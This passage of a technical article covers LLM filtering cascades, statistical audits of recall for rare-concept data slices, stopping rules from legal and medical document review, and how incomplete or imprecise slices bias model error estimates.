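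Hou and colleagues also combined ScaleDoc's proxy with the other systems' methods of setting thresholds. ScaleDoc met the accuracy target in 85% of runs with its own thresholds, 96% with LOTUS's method and 99% with BARGAIN's. The proxy decided roughly as many examples with LOTUS's method as with ScaleDoc's own, but BARGAIN's method cut the share of examples it decided from 51% to 21%.

*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) argues that BARGAIN and ScaleDoc are too cautious because they add a safety margin even where they have plenty of labels. The paper's method adds a margin only where labels are scarce, and it met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of the paper's queries.

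The proxy's cost matters too. Task Cascade, the fourth system that Hou and colleagues tested, has a language model design a series of simpler questions to ask before the real one. It cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as sending every example straight to the reference model.

### Accuracy targets and rare concepts

These studies mostly judge cascades by accuracy, the share of all examples on which the cascade agrees with the reference labeller. When a concept is rare, a cascade can be highly accurate and still miss every member. In the hypothetical pool, an empty slice is 97% accurate, so a cascade could return one and meet a 95% accuracy target without sending any comments to the reference labeller.

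This helps to explain why LOTUS met its target in 98% of Hou and colleagues' runs but failed so often in Marchant and colleagues' audit. Hou and colleagues gave LOTUS an accuracy target, which it doesn't normally have, and used the correct weights in its calculations. Marchant and colleagues required both precision and recall to reach the target. The tasks and models also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

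Hou and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the share of members in two of their pools. When 90% of the records were members, the systems' F1 scores were within 3 percentage points of each other. When only 10% were members, the scores differed by more than 20 points, although the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN hardly changed.

An accuracy target could guarantee high recall only if it were extremely strict. To guarantee 95% slice recall in the hypothetical pool, the cascade could make at most 15 mistakes in 10,000, an accuracy of 99.85%. The team would also need to know how rare the members were to set this target.

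An F1 target is safer because an F1 of 95% requires a recall of at least 90.5%. *Falcon* (Liu, Lan and colleagues, 2027) uses an F1 target by default and can also take a recall target, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. *CascadeFilter* (2026) limits the cascade's overall error rate relative to the reference model, so the slice can still come back empty. A team that needs a complete slice is better off setting a recall target directly.

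### Agreement with the reference model

Even a sound recall guarantee covers only the examples that the reference labeller would have accepted. Kang and colleagues note that a reference model may disagree with a human labeller, and Kim and colleagues say the standard convention in this field is to treat the model's answers as the truth. If the reference model rejects a comment that belongs in the slice, the cascade can reject it too without lowering measured recall.

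Suppose people would accept all 300 members in the hypothetical pool, but the reference model accepts 270 of them and nothing else. A cascade with 95% recall against the reference model has to keep 257 of those 270. Measured against people's judgements, its recall could be as low as 257 out of 300, or 86%. If the proxy automatically accepts some of the other 30, the slice becomes more complete, but those comments count as errors against the reference model.

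Missed examples can be harder to notice when the cheap and strong models come from the same family. Both may overlook comments that refer to Muslims only by implication. They would then agree on those comments, and their agreement would count as evidence that the cascade was working.

Some examples may never receive a reference label. In the audit, a content filter blocked up to 0.4% of the records in a pool, and Marchant and colleagues left them out. Omitting so few records hardly affects a comparison of methods, but 0.4% of the hypothetical pool is 40 comments. If the filter mostly blocked hostile comments about Muslims, it could remove more than a tenth of the slice.

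When people act as the reference labeller, as the biologists could for their hummingbird videos, the guarantee covers human judgement. If a model is the reference labeller, the team still needs people to check a sample of the comments that the cascade left out.

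## Measuring how many members are missing

The right size for that sample depends on how many missed members the team wants to rule out. Suppose a method returns 300 of the 10,000 comments in the hypothetical pool, and people read all 300 and accept 270. Another 30 members are among the 9,700 comments in the excluded pool, so slice recall is 90%, but the team doesn't know that.

### Why reading the slice can't show that it is complete

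Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from inside a selected set put no limit on the number of members outside it. Their proof compares two possible pools of 10,000 comments that share the same 300 selected comments and labels. None of the 9,700 excluded comments is a member in the first pool, while all of them are in the second. Any upper limit calculated from the labels is therefore the same for both pools. It must be at least 9,700 to be correct for the second pool, even though the first has no missing members.

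This remains true if the calculation also uses the text of every excluded comment and every proxy score. Anyone who has browsed the comments would know that the second pool is absurd, but that knowledge comes from looking at excluded comments or assuming something about them. A team might reasonably assume, for example, that its proxy gives members high scores, but it can't check this by reading the slice more carefully.

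### The fewest labels that could be enough

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove how many excluded examples an auditor has to read. Let $N_0$ be the size of the excluded pool and $m$ the number of missed members that the audit should rule out. The audit must meet two conditions. If $m$ or more members are missing, it passes the slice with a probability of at most $\delta$. If none are missing, it passes the slice with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. When none are missing, the average number of excluded examples that the auditor reads must then be at least

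$$(1-\beta-\delta)\,\frac{N_0}{m}$$

To see why, suppose an excluded pool contains no members, and then $m$ of its examples, chosen at random, are turned into members. An auditor who reads $T$ examples has at most an $mT/N_0$ chance of finding any of them. An auditor who finds none has the same labels as before and reaches the same verdict. With 15 hidden members and 300 labels, the chance of finding at least one is at most 46%, so an audit that always passes a complete slice would pass this incomplete one at least 54% of the time.

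Choosing each comment based on earlier labels doesn't help, because those labels contain no clue until the auditor finds the first hidden member. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, any valid audit needs at least 582 labels on average to rule out 15 missed members among 9,700 comments. A plain random sample needs 1,755, so a better design could save at most about two thirds of the labels.

The number of labels needed also grows with the size of the excluded pool. Another 100,000 comments about gardening would hardly slow down an active learning search, but they would raise that number from 1,755 to 19,859. A team that can safely remove such material should do so when it defines the pool.

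### The audit, step by step

1. Freeze the slice, the membership rule, the sample size and the allowed chance of error.
2. Draw examples uniformly at random from the excluded pool, without repeats.
3. Have people judge them by the membership rule, with the proxy's scores and the tested model's predictions hidden.
4. Calculate the largest number of missed members that is still compatible with the result.
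5. Combine that number with the number of members in the slice to get a lower bound on slice recall.

For step 4, suppose the auditor reads $n$ examples and finds $k$ members. If the excluded pool contains $m$ members, the number in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without repeats from a finite pool. The upper bound is the largest $m$ for which a result of $k$ or fewer still has a probability of at least $\delta$:

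$$M_U=\max\{m:\Pr[X\le k]\ge\delta\},\qquad X\sim\text{Hypergeometric}(N_0,m,n)$$

When the auditor finds no members, the probability is simply

$$\Pr[X=0]=\binom{N_0-m}{n}\Big/\binom{N_0}{n}$$

Suppose 30 of the 9,700 excluded comments are members, and that these 30 are a tenth of all members. A sample of 300 excluded comments would still contain none of them 38.9% of the time.

To find what the clean sample does rule out, the team raises $m$ until the probability falls below 5%. It is 5.1% for 94 missed members and 4.98% for 95, so $M_U$ is 94. With 270 members in the slice, recall is at least

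$$\frac{270}{270+94}=74.2\%$$

with 95% confidence.

Lawyers often report *elusion*, the share of the excluded pool that is relevant. It can be misleading for a rare concept. In this audit, 94 missed members would be a quarter of the complete slice, even though fewer than 1% of the excluded comments are members.

The table shows how many labels the team needs for other recall targets if the auditor finds no members.

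| Recall to certify | Most members that can be missing | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67 | 417 |
| 90% | 30 | 893 |
| 95% | 14 | 1,755 |
| 99% | 2 | 6,126 |

Labeling 1,755 comments at ten seconds each takes about five hours. For 99%, the auditor has to read 63% of the excluded pool, so the team might as well label the rest too.

For a continuing stream of logs, where the sample consists of independent draws, the binomial distribution replaces the hypergeometric. If $n$ draws contain no members, the upper bound on the share of excluded examples that are members is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 300 draws, the bound is 0.99%, which allows up to 96 missed members among 9,700 comments, compared with 94 under the hypergeometric.

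The calculation so far assumes that people have read the whole slice. If a language model built the slice, the team may not know how many of its examples are members, and has to sample the slice as well as the excluded examples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 300 excluded sentences contains no relevant ones, so the filter missed at most 853. A sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so the filter found at least 4,983. Each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, so recall is at least 85% with 95% confidence.

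That is better than the 74% in the running example, although the auditor again read 300 excluded items and found no members. The filter's slice has about 18 times as many members, so missing several hundred lowers its recall less.

### When the auditor finds members

A sample of 300 from the running example's excluded pool will usually contain at least one of the 30 missed members.

| Members in the sample | Chance of this result | Upper bound on missed members | Recall certified |
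|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 94 | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 150 | 64% |
| 2 | 17% | 199 | 58% |

The team can report the lower figure or repair the slice. The members in the sample help with the repair because they show what kind of comment the search missed. If they all refer to Muslims by implication, for example, the team can search for more comments like them.

The repaired slice needs a new random sample. Suppose the auditor finds one missed member, a comment about Turkey's AKP, and the team adds "AKP" as a keyword. Even if the keyword brings in only that comment, the old sample now contains no missed members, so reusing it would raise the certified recall from 64% to 74%. The team chose the repair to fix an error in the sample, so the sample no longer represents the rest of the pool.

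Nobody has to read the same comments again, though. The member goes into the slice, the 299 non-members come out of the excluded pool, and the next audit draws only from unread comments.

Repeating an audit until it passes also raises the chance of accepting an incomplete slice. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, describe a common practice in legal review called *accept on zero*. The team searches until it seems to have found everything, samples the unread documents, and stops if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise it adds the sample to the training data, searches some more and draws another sample. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a slice that falls just short, and the extra searching doesn't improve the slice, there is a 23% chance that it passes at least one of five tests.

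A team that expects up to five rounds can allow a 1% chance of error in each. Certifying 95% recall would then take 2,563 labels with no misses, instead of 1,755.

The team can also fix several slices of increasing size before the audit, such as the first 300, 600 and 1,000 results of a search. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the team can set a limit on missed members, test the largest slice first, move to smaller ones as long as each passes, and keep the last one that passed. As with BARGAIN's ordered thresholds, every test can use the full 5%.

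### Stopping rules from document review

Medical researchers who compile all the studies on a treatment, and lawyers who search for evidence, often rank documents by active learning and read down the list. Many use simple rules to decide when to stop. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), 57 of 96 research reviews that excluded studies automatically did not state their stopping criterion.

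One simple rule is to estimate the total number of members from an initial sample and stop once that many have been found. *When to stop reviewing* (2026) gives the example of a sample of 100 studies with five relevant ones, which suggests 500 in a collection of 10,000. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 160 to 1,130. If the true number is 300, the team will read the whole collection without reaching 500, and if it is 1,000, they will stop with half the relevant studies missing.

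Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose a test that works much like the audit. At some point the reviewers stop following the ranking and read the remaining documents in random order. Suppose they had found $a$ members before the switch and have now found $s$ in total. For a recall target of $\tau$, the smallest number of members that could have remained at the switch if recall is still below the target is

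$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{s}{\tau}-a+1\right\rfloor$$

The reviewers calculate how likely they would be to find so few members in the random sample if $K$ had remained, and stop when that probability is below 5%. In the running example, $a$ is 270 and $K$ is 15, so they would need the same 1,755 labels if they found no more members. Unlike in an audit, any members they find join the slice and count towards its recall. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) evaluates Buscarpy, an open-source library that implements the test.

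Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compared four rules on 21 sets of documents from completed reviews, with a target of 95% recall.

| Rule | Runs that missed the target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on a random sample | 3.3% | 15% on average |
| Same test on the latest documents in the ranking | 1.0% | 17% on average |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Stop at a total estimated from an initial sample | 40% | Most often none |

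The savings were small partly because some collections contained few relevant documents. In one, the reviewers had found 45 of the 47 relevant documents, with 5,029 documents still unread. To show that recall had reached 95%, they had to rule out the possibility that three or more relevant documents remained, which would take at least 3,176 random draws.

The second rule in the table treats the documents reviewers have just read from the ranking as if they were a random sample. This is cautious as long as the ranking puts members ahead of non-members, but risky if the membership classifier has ranked a whole kind of member low. The random-sample test doesn't depend on the ranking. Its weakness is that reviewers check the result repeatedly, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen didn't formally correct for this. In simulations, however, the test stopped too early in close to the intended 5% of trials.

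Lewis and colleagues avoid repeated testing by drawing the sample before the search begins. One group of people labels random documents until they have found $r$ members, which they hide from the searchers. The search stops when the searchers have found $j$ of these hidden members.

The obvious choice for 80% recall is to stop when the search has found 80% of them, but that is too early. The eighth of ten hidden members turns up, on average, when the search has found only about 73% of all members. For a recall target $t$ and an allowed error $\alpha$, Lewis and colleagues instead use the smallest $j$ that satisfies

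$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{r}{i}t^i(1-t)^{r-i}\ge 1-\alpha$$

The sum approximates the probability that the search has found fewer than $j$ hidden members by the time it has found a fraction $t$ of all members. If that probability is at least 95%, the search will probably find the $j$-th hidden member only after recall has reached $t$. The team fixes $j$ in advance, so there is one stopping point and no series of tests. The table gives values for 80% recall and 95% confidence. The last column shows how many random comments the team would have to label in the hypothetical pool, where 3% are members.

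| Hidden members | Stop after finding | Average recall at that point | Random comments to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 467 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 733 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 1,667 |

Lewis and colleagues recommend larger samples, because recall far above the target means a lot of extra reading. On one news topic, the longest of 100 runs took 14 times as much reading with 14 hidden members as with 30. The extra recall is useful for building a complete slice, but 14 is still a fragile choice, because if the searchers reject just one hidden member, they will never find all 14 and the search will run to the end of the pool.

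### Stopping when the answer is settled

Two papers from 2026 argue that recall is the wrong target when people read documents in order to make a decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose that reviewers continue only if

$$\rho\times\text{EVPI}>c$$

Here $\rho$ is the chance that the next document contains useful evidence, $c$ is the cost of reading it, and EVPI, the expected value of perfect information, is how much better the decision would be on average if the reviewer knew the truth. For example, a patent examiner can reject an application after finding one earlier description of the invention, and finding nine more would not change the decision.

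In a test on 1,000 patent applications, half of them invalid, the simplest version of the rule required reading about six documents per application and reached the right decision 92% of the time. The rule from Lewis and colleagues required reading 2,148 and was always right. Fletcher and Stevenson judge the first to be much better, largely because of how they scored the results. A right decision scored 0.5 more than a wrong one, and each document read subtracted 0.001, so reading more than 500 documents lowered the score by more than a right decision could raise it. If the penalty for mistakes were much larger, as it is when a regulator relies on the result, the ranking could reverse.

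*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses a rule that needs no prices. Reviewers want to know whether a medical test detects more than 75% of cases. They update their estimate of this rate after each relevant study and stop once its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above or below 75%. The table compares this rule with two older ones on 135 such questions. The "knee" rule stops when the rate of finding new studies falls sharply, and the "target" rule stops when the search has found three hidden relevant studies.

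| Rule | Same conclusion as all the evidence | Reading saved | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 92.6% | 74.1% | 41.5% |
| Knee | 98.1% | 74.7% | 90.9% |
| Target | 99.6% | 48.6% | 99.9% |

The new rule saves much more reading than the target rule, but the knee rule saves just as much, reaches the right conclusion more often and finds more than twice as many of the studies. The new rule did better on a second question, whether the test gives false alarms in fewer than 10% of healthy people. There it saved 85% of the reading and reached the right conclusion 97% of the time, compared with 75% and 99% for the knee rule. The new rule also checks an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every study, which makes it more likely to stop too early than the 95% suggests.

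The equivalent for a slice would be to stop searching once the performance gap is clearly larger or smaller than the size that matters. A team could then settle some questions with 100 members instead of 300, but stopping early is risky because a confidence interval covers only chance variation among examples like those already found. It doesn't account for how the model handles the less typical members that a search tends to find last.

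A slice also usually has more than one use, so a team that stops searching once it has answered its current question may later have too few members to compare two versions of the model. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) studies a similar stopping rule for medical reviews and recommends monitoring several criteria in parallel, including whether the search has found all the subgroups that matter. Stopping early makes most sense when a few examples are enough to answer the question, as when a team only wants to know whether a classifier ever flags a quotation from the Quran.

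### Mistakes by the auditor

All these calculations treat the auditor's labels as correct. If the auditor overlooks members, the bound on missed members is too low. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that dividing the binomial bound by $s$ corrects it when the auditor has at least a known chance $s$ of recognising any given member. In the opioid study, the contract lawyers accepted 66% of the documents that the expert accepted. If an auditor had a 66% chance of recognising each member, a clean sample of 300 would allow 146 missed members instead of 96, and the certified recall would fall to 65%.

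The correction requires that minimum chance for every member, not just on average. An auditor who recognises every comment that names Muslims but never recognises an implied reference may score well on average, yet $s$ is zero and the audit provides no evidence about the implied references. The same is true if the language model that built the slice also audits it, since it will tend to reject the same comments again.

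Mistakes in the other direction make a complete slice look incomplete. Suppose the auditor wrongly accepts one in 200 excluded comments as members. A sample of 1,755 excluded comments would then contain about nine apparent misses even if the slice were complete. An expert should therefore recheck every comment that the auditor accepts. The team can mix these comments with doubtful ones from inside the slice and hide which are which, so that the expert doesn't simply reject all the apparent misses.

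Since even careful judges disagree about membership, the report of an audit should name whoever made the final decisions.

### Whether proxy scores save labels

Since most missed members probably have fairly high proxy scores, sampling the whole excluded pool evenly seems wasteful. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a *stratified* audit, which divides the pool into groups by score, samples some groups more heavily, computes a bound for each group, and adds the bounds together. The total is valid regardless of the proxy's quality, provided the team fixes the groups in advance and divides the allowed chance of error among them.

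But this rarely saves many labels when the aim is to show that few members are missing. Suppose 700 of the 9,700 excluded comments have fairly high scores. If the auditor reads all 700 and finds no members, the other 9,000 could still contain 15. Ruling that out takes another 1,629 labels, for a total of 2,329, compared with 1,755 for a plain random sample. Trusting the proxy about the 9,000 would save those labels, but the result would then depend on the proxy being right about the examples where its errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

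The scores are much more useful for repairing the slice. If 25 of the 30 missed members are among the 700, the team will find them by reading all 700, while 700 random comments would contain about two missed members. The slice then has 295 of the 300 members, a recall of 98%, and the team can audit the 9,000 unread comments.

Certifying 95% recall for the repaired slice takes 1,536 labels if the auditor finds no missing members among them. If five members are still missing, the auditor will find none only 39% of the time. A plan that allows the auditor to find up to two needs about 3,100 labels, and the slice will pass about 77% of the time. The team would then have read about 3,800 comments after the first search, which would take 10 to 11 hours at ten seconds each, compared with 27 hours for the whole excluded pool.

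## Scoring a model on an imperfect slice

Unless a team reads the whole pool, it will probably score the model on a slice that is missing a few comments that belong and includes some that don't. How much this distorts the score depends on how the model did on both groups of comments.

### Missing members

Suppose the tested model gets a share $e$ of all members wrong. The search finds each of those members with probability $a$, and each member that the model got right with probability $b$. The error rate on the slice is then about

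$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)b}$$

The denominator is the slice recall. The formula gives the true error rate only if $a=b$ (or if the model gets all the members right or all of them wrong). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly argue that leaving out training examples at random mostly makes results less precise, while leaving them out systematically can bias the results.

In the hypothetical pool, the toxicity classifier gets 36 of the 300 members wrong, an error rate of 12%. A slice with 90% recall leaves out 30 of the 300 members.

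| Errors among the 30 missing members | Errors in the slice of 270 | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 32 | 11.9% |
| 9 | 27 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 6 | 2.2% |

The measured error rate can fall much further than it can rise, because errors are a minority of the slice. Missing 30 successes would leave 234 successes, while missing 30 errors would leave only six errors.

### Best and worst cases

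An audit limits how many members can be missing, which in turn limits the true error rate. If the slice has $n$ members, of which the model got $k$ wrong, and at most $M_U$ others are missing, then

$$\frac{k}{n+M_U}\;\le\;e\;\le\;\frac{k+M_U}{n+M_U}$$

The lower limit assumes that the model got all the missing members right, and the upper limit that it got them all wrong. The table gives both limits for the slice of 270 members, with 27 errors, and for the repaired slice of 295, with 35 errors. In both cases the auditor found no missing members, and the limits have the same 95% confidence as the audit.

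| Slice | Labels in the audit | Most that can be missing | Measured error rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 members | 300 | 94 | 10.0% | 7.4% to 33.2% |
| 295 members | 1,536 | 15 | 11.9% | 11.3% to 16.1% |

On a test set, the team can narrow the range with less reading, because it already knows which excluded comments the classifier got wrong. Of the 9,700 comments outside the first slice, it got 970 wrong. Suppose people read all 970, mixed with 300 random comments that the classifier got right so that they can't tell which are which. They find nine members among the errors and none among the successes. The team now knows that the classifier got exactly 36 members wrong in total, and at most 85 missing members right. The true error rate is therefore between 36 out of 364 and 36 out of 279, or 9.9% and 12.9%.

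This takes 1,270 labels. A plain random sample of the same size would give a range of 9.3% to 16.5% if it contained no members, but with 30 members missing, the sample would contain none of them only about 1.5% of the time. The team shouldn't add the nine errors to the slice and score it again, because that would give the upper limit of 12.9%. The method doesn't work on production logs unless someone has recorded the correct answers.

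### Why missing members are often difficult ones

The worst case, in which the model fails on every missing member, is unlikely, but the model may well fail on missing members more often than usual. For example, both the language model that labels membership and the toxicity classifier can mislabel a sarcastic comment that refers to Muslims only by implication.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated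 nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a different kind of automatic judge. The paper's data can't show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

This evidence is indirect because the models in each study did the same task. A membership labeller and a toxicity classifier label comments for different properties, so their errors may overlap less.

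The missing members can also be easy ones, like the 40 implied references that a keyword search misses in the hypothetical pool. Whether easy or hard members are missing depends partly on the search method, as in the photograph searches by Johnson and colleagues. The model's performance on any missing members that an audit finds is the most direct evidence of the direction of the bias.

A related bias arises when a language model also grades the tested model's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that such a judge marks wrong answers as correct when they match its own mistakes, so it overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and tested model against known correct answers.

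### Comments that don't belong

Suppose a language model finds 95% of the 300 members and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 9,700 comments. The slice contains 285 members and 194 other comments, so its precision is about 60%. If $P$ is the slice precision and $f$ is the tested model's error rate on the comments that don't belong, the measured error rate is

$$Pe+(1-P)f$$

Suppose the classifier has a serious weakness, getting 30% of members wrong but only 10% of everything else. On a slice with 60% precision, the measured error rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%, or 22%. The performance gap against non-members falls from 20 points to 12, because it shrinks in proportion to the slice's precision.

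This helps explain why Yang and colleagues argue that moderately accurate slices can still be useful for evaluating models. Adding ordinary comments to a slice makes a gap smaller but doesn't reverse it. In their Civil Comments test, four of the five weak slices had a smaller gap in SemSlicer's version than in the labelled one. But the comments that don't belong may come from another group on which the model is weak, as probably happened in SemSlicer's one false alarm.

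A person can remove the non-members by reading all 479 comments in the slice, which takes about 80 minutes. If the slice is too large for that, the person can read a random sample and calculate the error rate on only the sampled comments that belong. Neither method helps with the 15 missing members.

### Bias from predicted membership

Missing members and false members can exaggerate a gap instead of shrinking it when the same information predicts both membership and the outcome. American credit card and auto lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination. These estimates supported a $98 million fine against an auto lender, but studies found that the method seemed to overstate disparities.

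*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why with an example of two neighbourhoods, each with 100 loan applicants. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the low-income one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group. An analyst who assigns every applicant to their neighbourhood's majority group would report approval rates of 100% and 0%. The analyst's slice of disadvantaged applicants leaves out the 30 who got loans and includes 30 advantaged applicants who didn't.

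Chen and colleagues propose weighting each applicant by the probability that they belong to a group. An applicant from the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. The table also shows a second policy, under which the bank favours disadvantaged applicants at each income level but still approves more people with high incomes.

| Policy | True gap in approval rates | Gap using the majority group | Gap using weights |
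|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Disadvantaged applicants favoured at each income | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

With enough data, the bias of the weighted average for group $u$ is

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(1(A=u),Y\mid Z)]}{\Pr(A=u)}$$

where $A$ is the true group, $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ is the information used to predict the group. The bias is zero if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same $Z$, as under the first policy. Under the second policy, the bank treats neighbours from different groups differently, so weighting doesn't remove all the bias.

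Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications where the applicants' race was known. Assigning people to groups overstated the disparities, while weighting understated them. Requiring more confidence before assigning anyone increased the overstatement, and a 90% threshold left 63% of applicants unclassified.

A team could apply the same weighting to a slice by counting each comment in proportion to its proxy score. This gives the right error rate only if, among comments with the same score, the classifier is equally likely to be wrong on members and non-members. That assumption is hard to defend when the team suspects that references to Muslims cause the errors.

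*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out that both methods can be biased even when the probabilities are accurate and well calibrated. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that more data doesn't fix the first method, because the result approaches the average for people assigned to a group, which can differ from the average for its actual members. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) bounds the possible bias of weighting by having the analyst state how strongly the outcome might depend on group membership. In its simulations, modest bounds were enough to cover the true bias.

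### When a sample of members is enough

A random sample of members gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because every member is equally likely to be in it, whether the model got it right or wrong. But the team can't draw that sample from an incomplete slice, since the missing members could not be selected. The team has to sample from the whole pool and decide which examples are members.

A random sample works well for common concepts. If half the comments in a pool meet the criterion, 800 random comments will contain about 400 members, enough to measure an accuracy of 88% to within about 3 percentage points. If only 3% meet it, 800 comments will contain about 24 members, and the margin grows to about 13 points. Completeness therefore matters most when members are few and the team needs every one.

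Completeness also matters when errors are rare. If the classifier got only three of the 300 members wrong, a random sample of 50 members would miss all three 58% of the time.

Some tasks require finding every case, regardless of the statistics. For example, a company may need to contact every customer its chatbot misinformed about refunds.

### The pool and the future

If the slice is complete and the labels are right, the classifier's accuracy on the pool's comments about Muslims is exactly 264 out of 300, or 88%. Its accuracy on future comments is still uncertain, because the 300 are only a sample of what people might write. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two measures benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, two language models may differ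 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For future comments, the 95% interval around 88% depends on the number of members:

| Members scored | Right | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 76.2% to 94.4% | 18 points |
| 300 | 264 | 83.8% to 91.2% | 7 points |

These are Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for small samples. The more familiar interval, based on a normal approximation, is often too narrow. In simulations from *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 examples. If a model gets all 50 examples right, the normal interval has zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

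Both types of interval require the examples to be independent. If 40 of the 300 comments came from one argument under one news article, they would provide less information than 40 unrelated comments. The intervals also don't account for changes in what people write, such as new slang.

If the model's answers vary from run to run, even accuracy on a complete slice is uncertain. The team can reduce that uncertainty by running each example several times.

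### Weighting a small sample

To estimate accuracy without finding every member, a team can sample likely members more heavily and correct for it with weights, as SUPG does when it sets a threshold. If it draws example $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat e=\frac{\sum_i m_i r_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i m_i/\pi_i}$$

where the sums cover the sampled examples, $m_i$ is 1 for a member and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is 1 if the tested model was wrong. A member with a low chance of selection counts for more, because it stands for more comments that the team didn't read.

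Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, used weights like these to count hate crimes in 1.46 million Swedish police reports from 2022. Official statistics included only reports that police officers had flagged, and experts confirmed 2,695 of those as hate crimes. Waldetoft and colleagues trained a classifier on data from earlier years, drew 200 reports with probabilities proportional to its scores, and read them. They estimated a total of 6,051 hate crimes, with a 95% interval of 4,955 to 7,147. By this estimate, police had flagged only about 45% of the hate crimes. A uniform random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports to be equally precise.

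They also split the reports into those the classifier had accepted and those it had rejected, and read 100 from each group. They found 60 hate crimes in the accepted sample and none in the rejected sample. The standard formula therefore gave an estimate of zero for all the rejected reports and a total of only 4,618, with a misleadingly small standard error of 263. A method that also used the classifier's scores for the rejected reports gave 6,193, with a more realistic standard error of 1,220.

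*Accelerating Approximate Aggregation Queries with Expensive Predicates* (Kang, Guibas and colleagues, 2021) estimates averages over members directly. Its system, ABAE, sorts the pool by proxy score and divides it into equal-sized groups. It labels a few examples from each group, then spends the remaining labels in proportion to $\sqrt{p_k}\,\sigma_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of group $k$ that are members and $\sigma_k$ is how much the measured quantity varies among those members. On six datasets, uniform sampling needed up to 2.3 times as many labels as ABAE.

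The gain can be larger for a rare concept with a good proxy. If we use the proxy scores from the cascade example and allocate 500 labels by a similar rule, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with more than 8 for a uniform sample.

The group with the lowest scores is again the weak point. It has three members among 7,000 comments, so a sample of 95 from it will usually contain none, and the calculated margin of error then won't account for them. About one time in 25, the sample will contain one, which will count as 74 members. If the classifier got that one wrong, the estimated error rate would jump from 12% to about 30%. Kang and colleagues calculate their intervals by repeatedly resampling the labelled examples, which can't reveal members missing from the sample.

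### Combining model labels with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts with a model's labels for the whole pool and uses a random sample of human labels to correct them. For a fixed pool, the estimate is

$$\lambda\,\bar g+\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}(Z_j-\lambda g_j)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the model's average label over the pool, $L$ is the number of human-labeled examples, and $Z_j$ and $g_j$ are the human and model labels for example $j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased.

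Suppose a language model labels 479 of the 10,000 comments as members, as in the earlier example. People read a random 1,000 of the comments and find 30 members, while the model labeled 48 of the same 1,000 as members. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated share of members is 4.79% − 1.8% = 2.99%, or 299 comments. The standard error is about 43 comments, compared with 51 for the human labels alone. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.6 reduces it to 34, because the model's labels are informative but include too many false members to be given full weight.

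The team can use the same method to estimate how many members the classifier got wrong, then divide that by the estimated number of members to get an error rate. But only three or four such comments will appear in a random 1,000, so the error rate will be very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to samples that favour some examples, which would let the team read more of the likely members.

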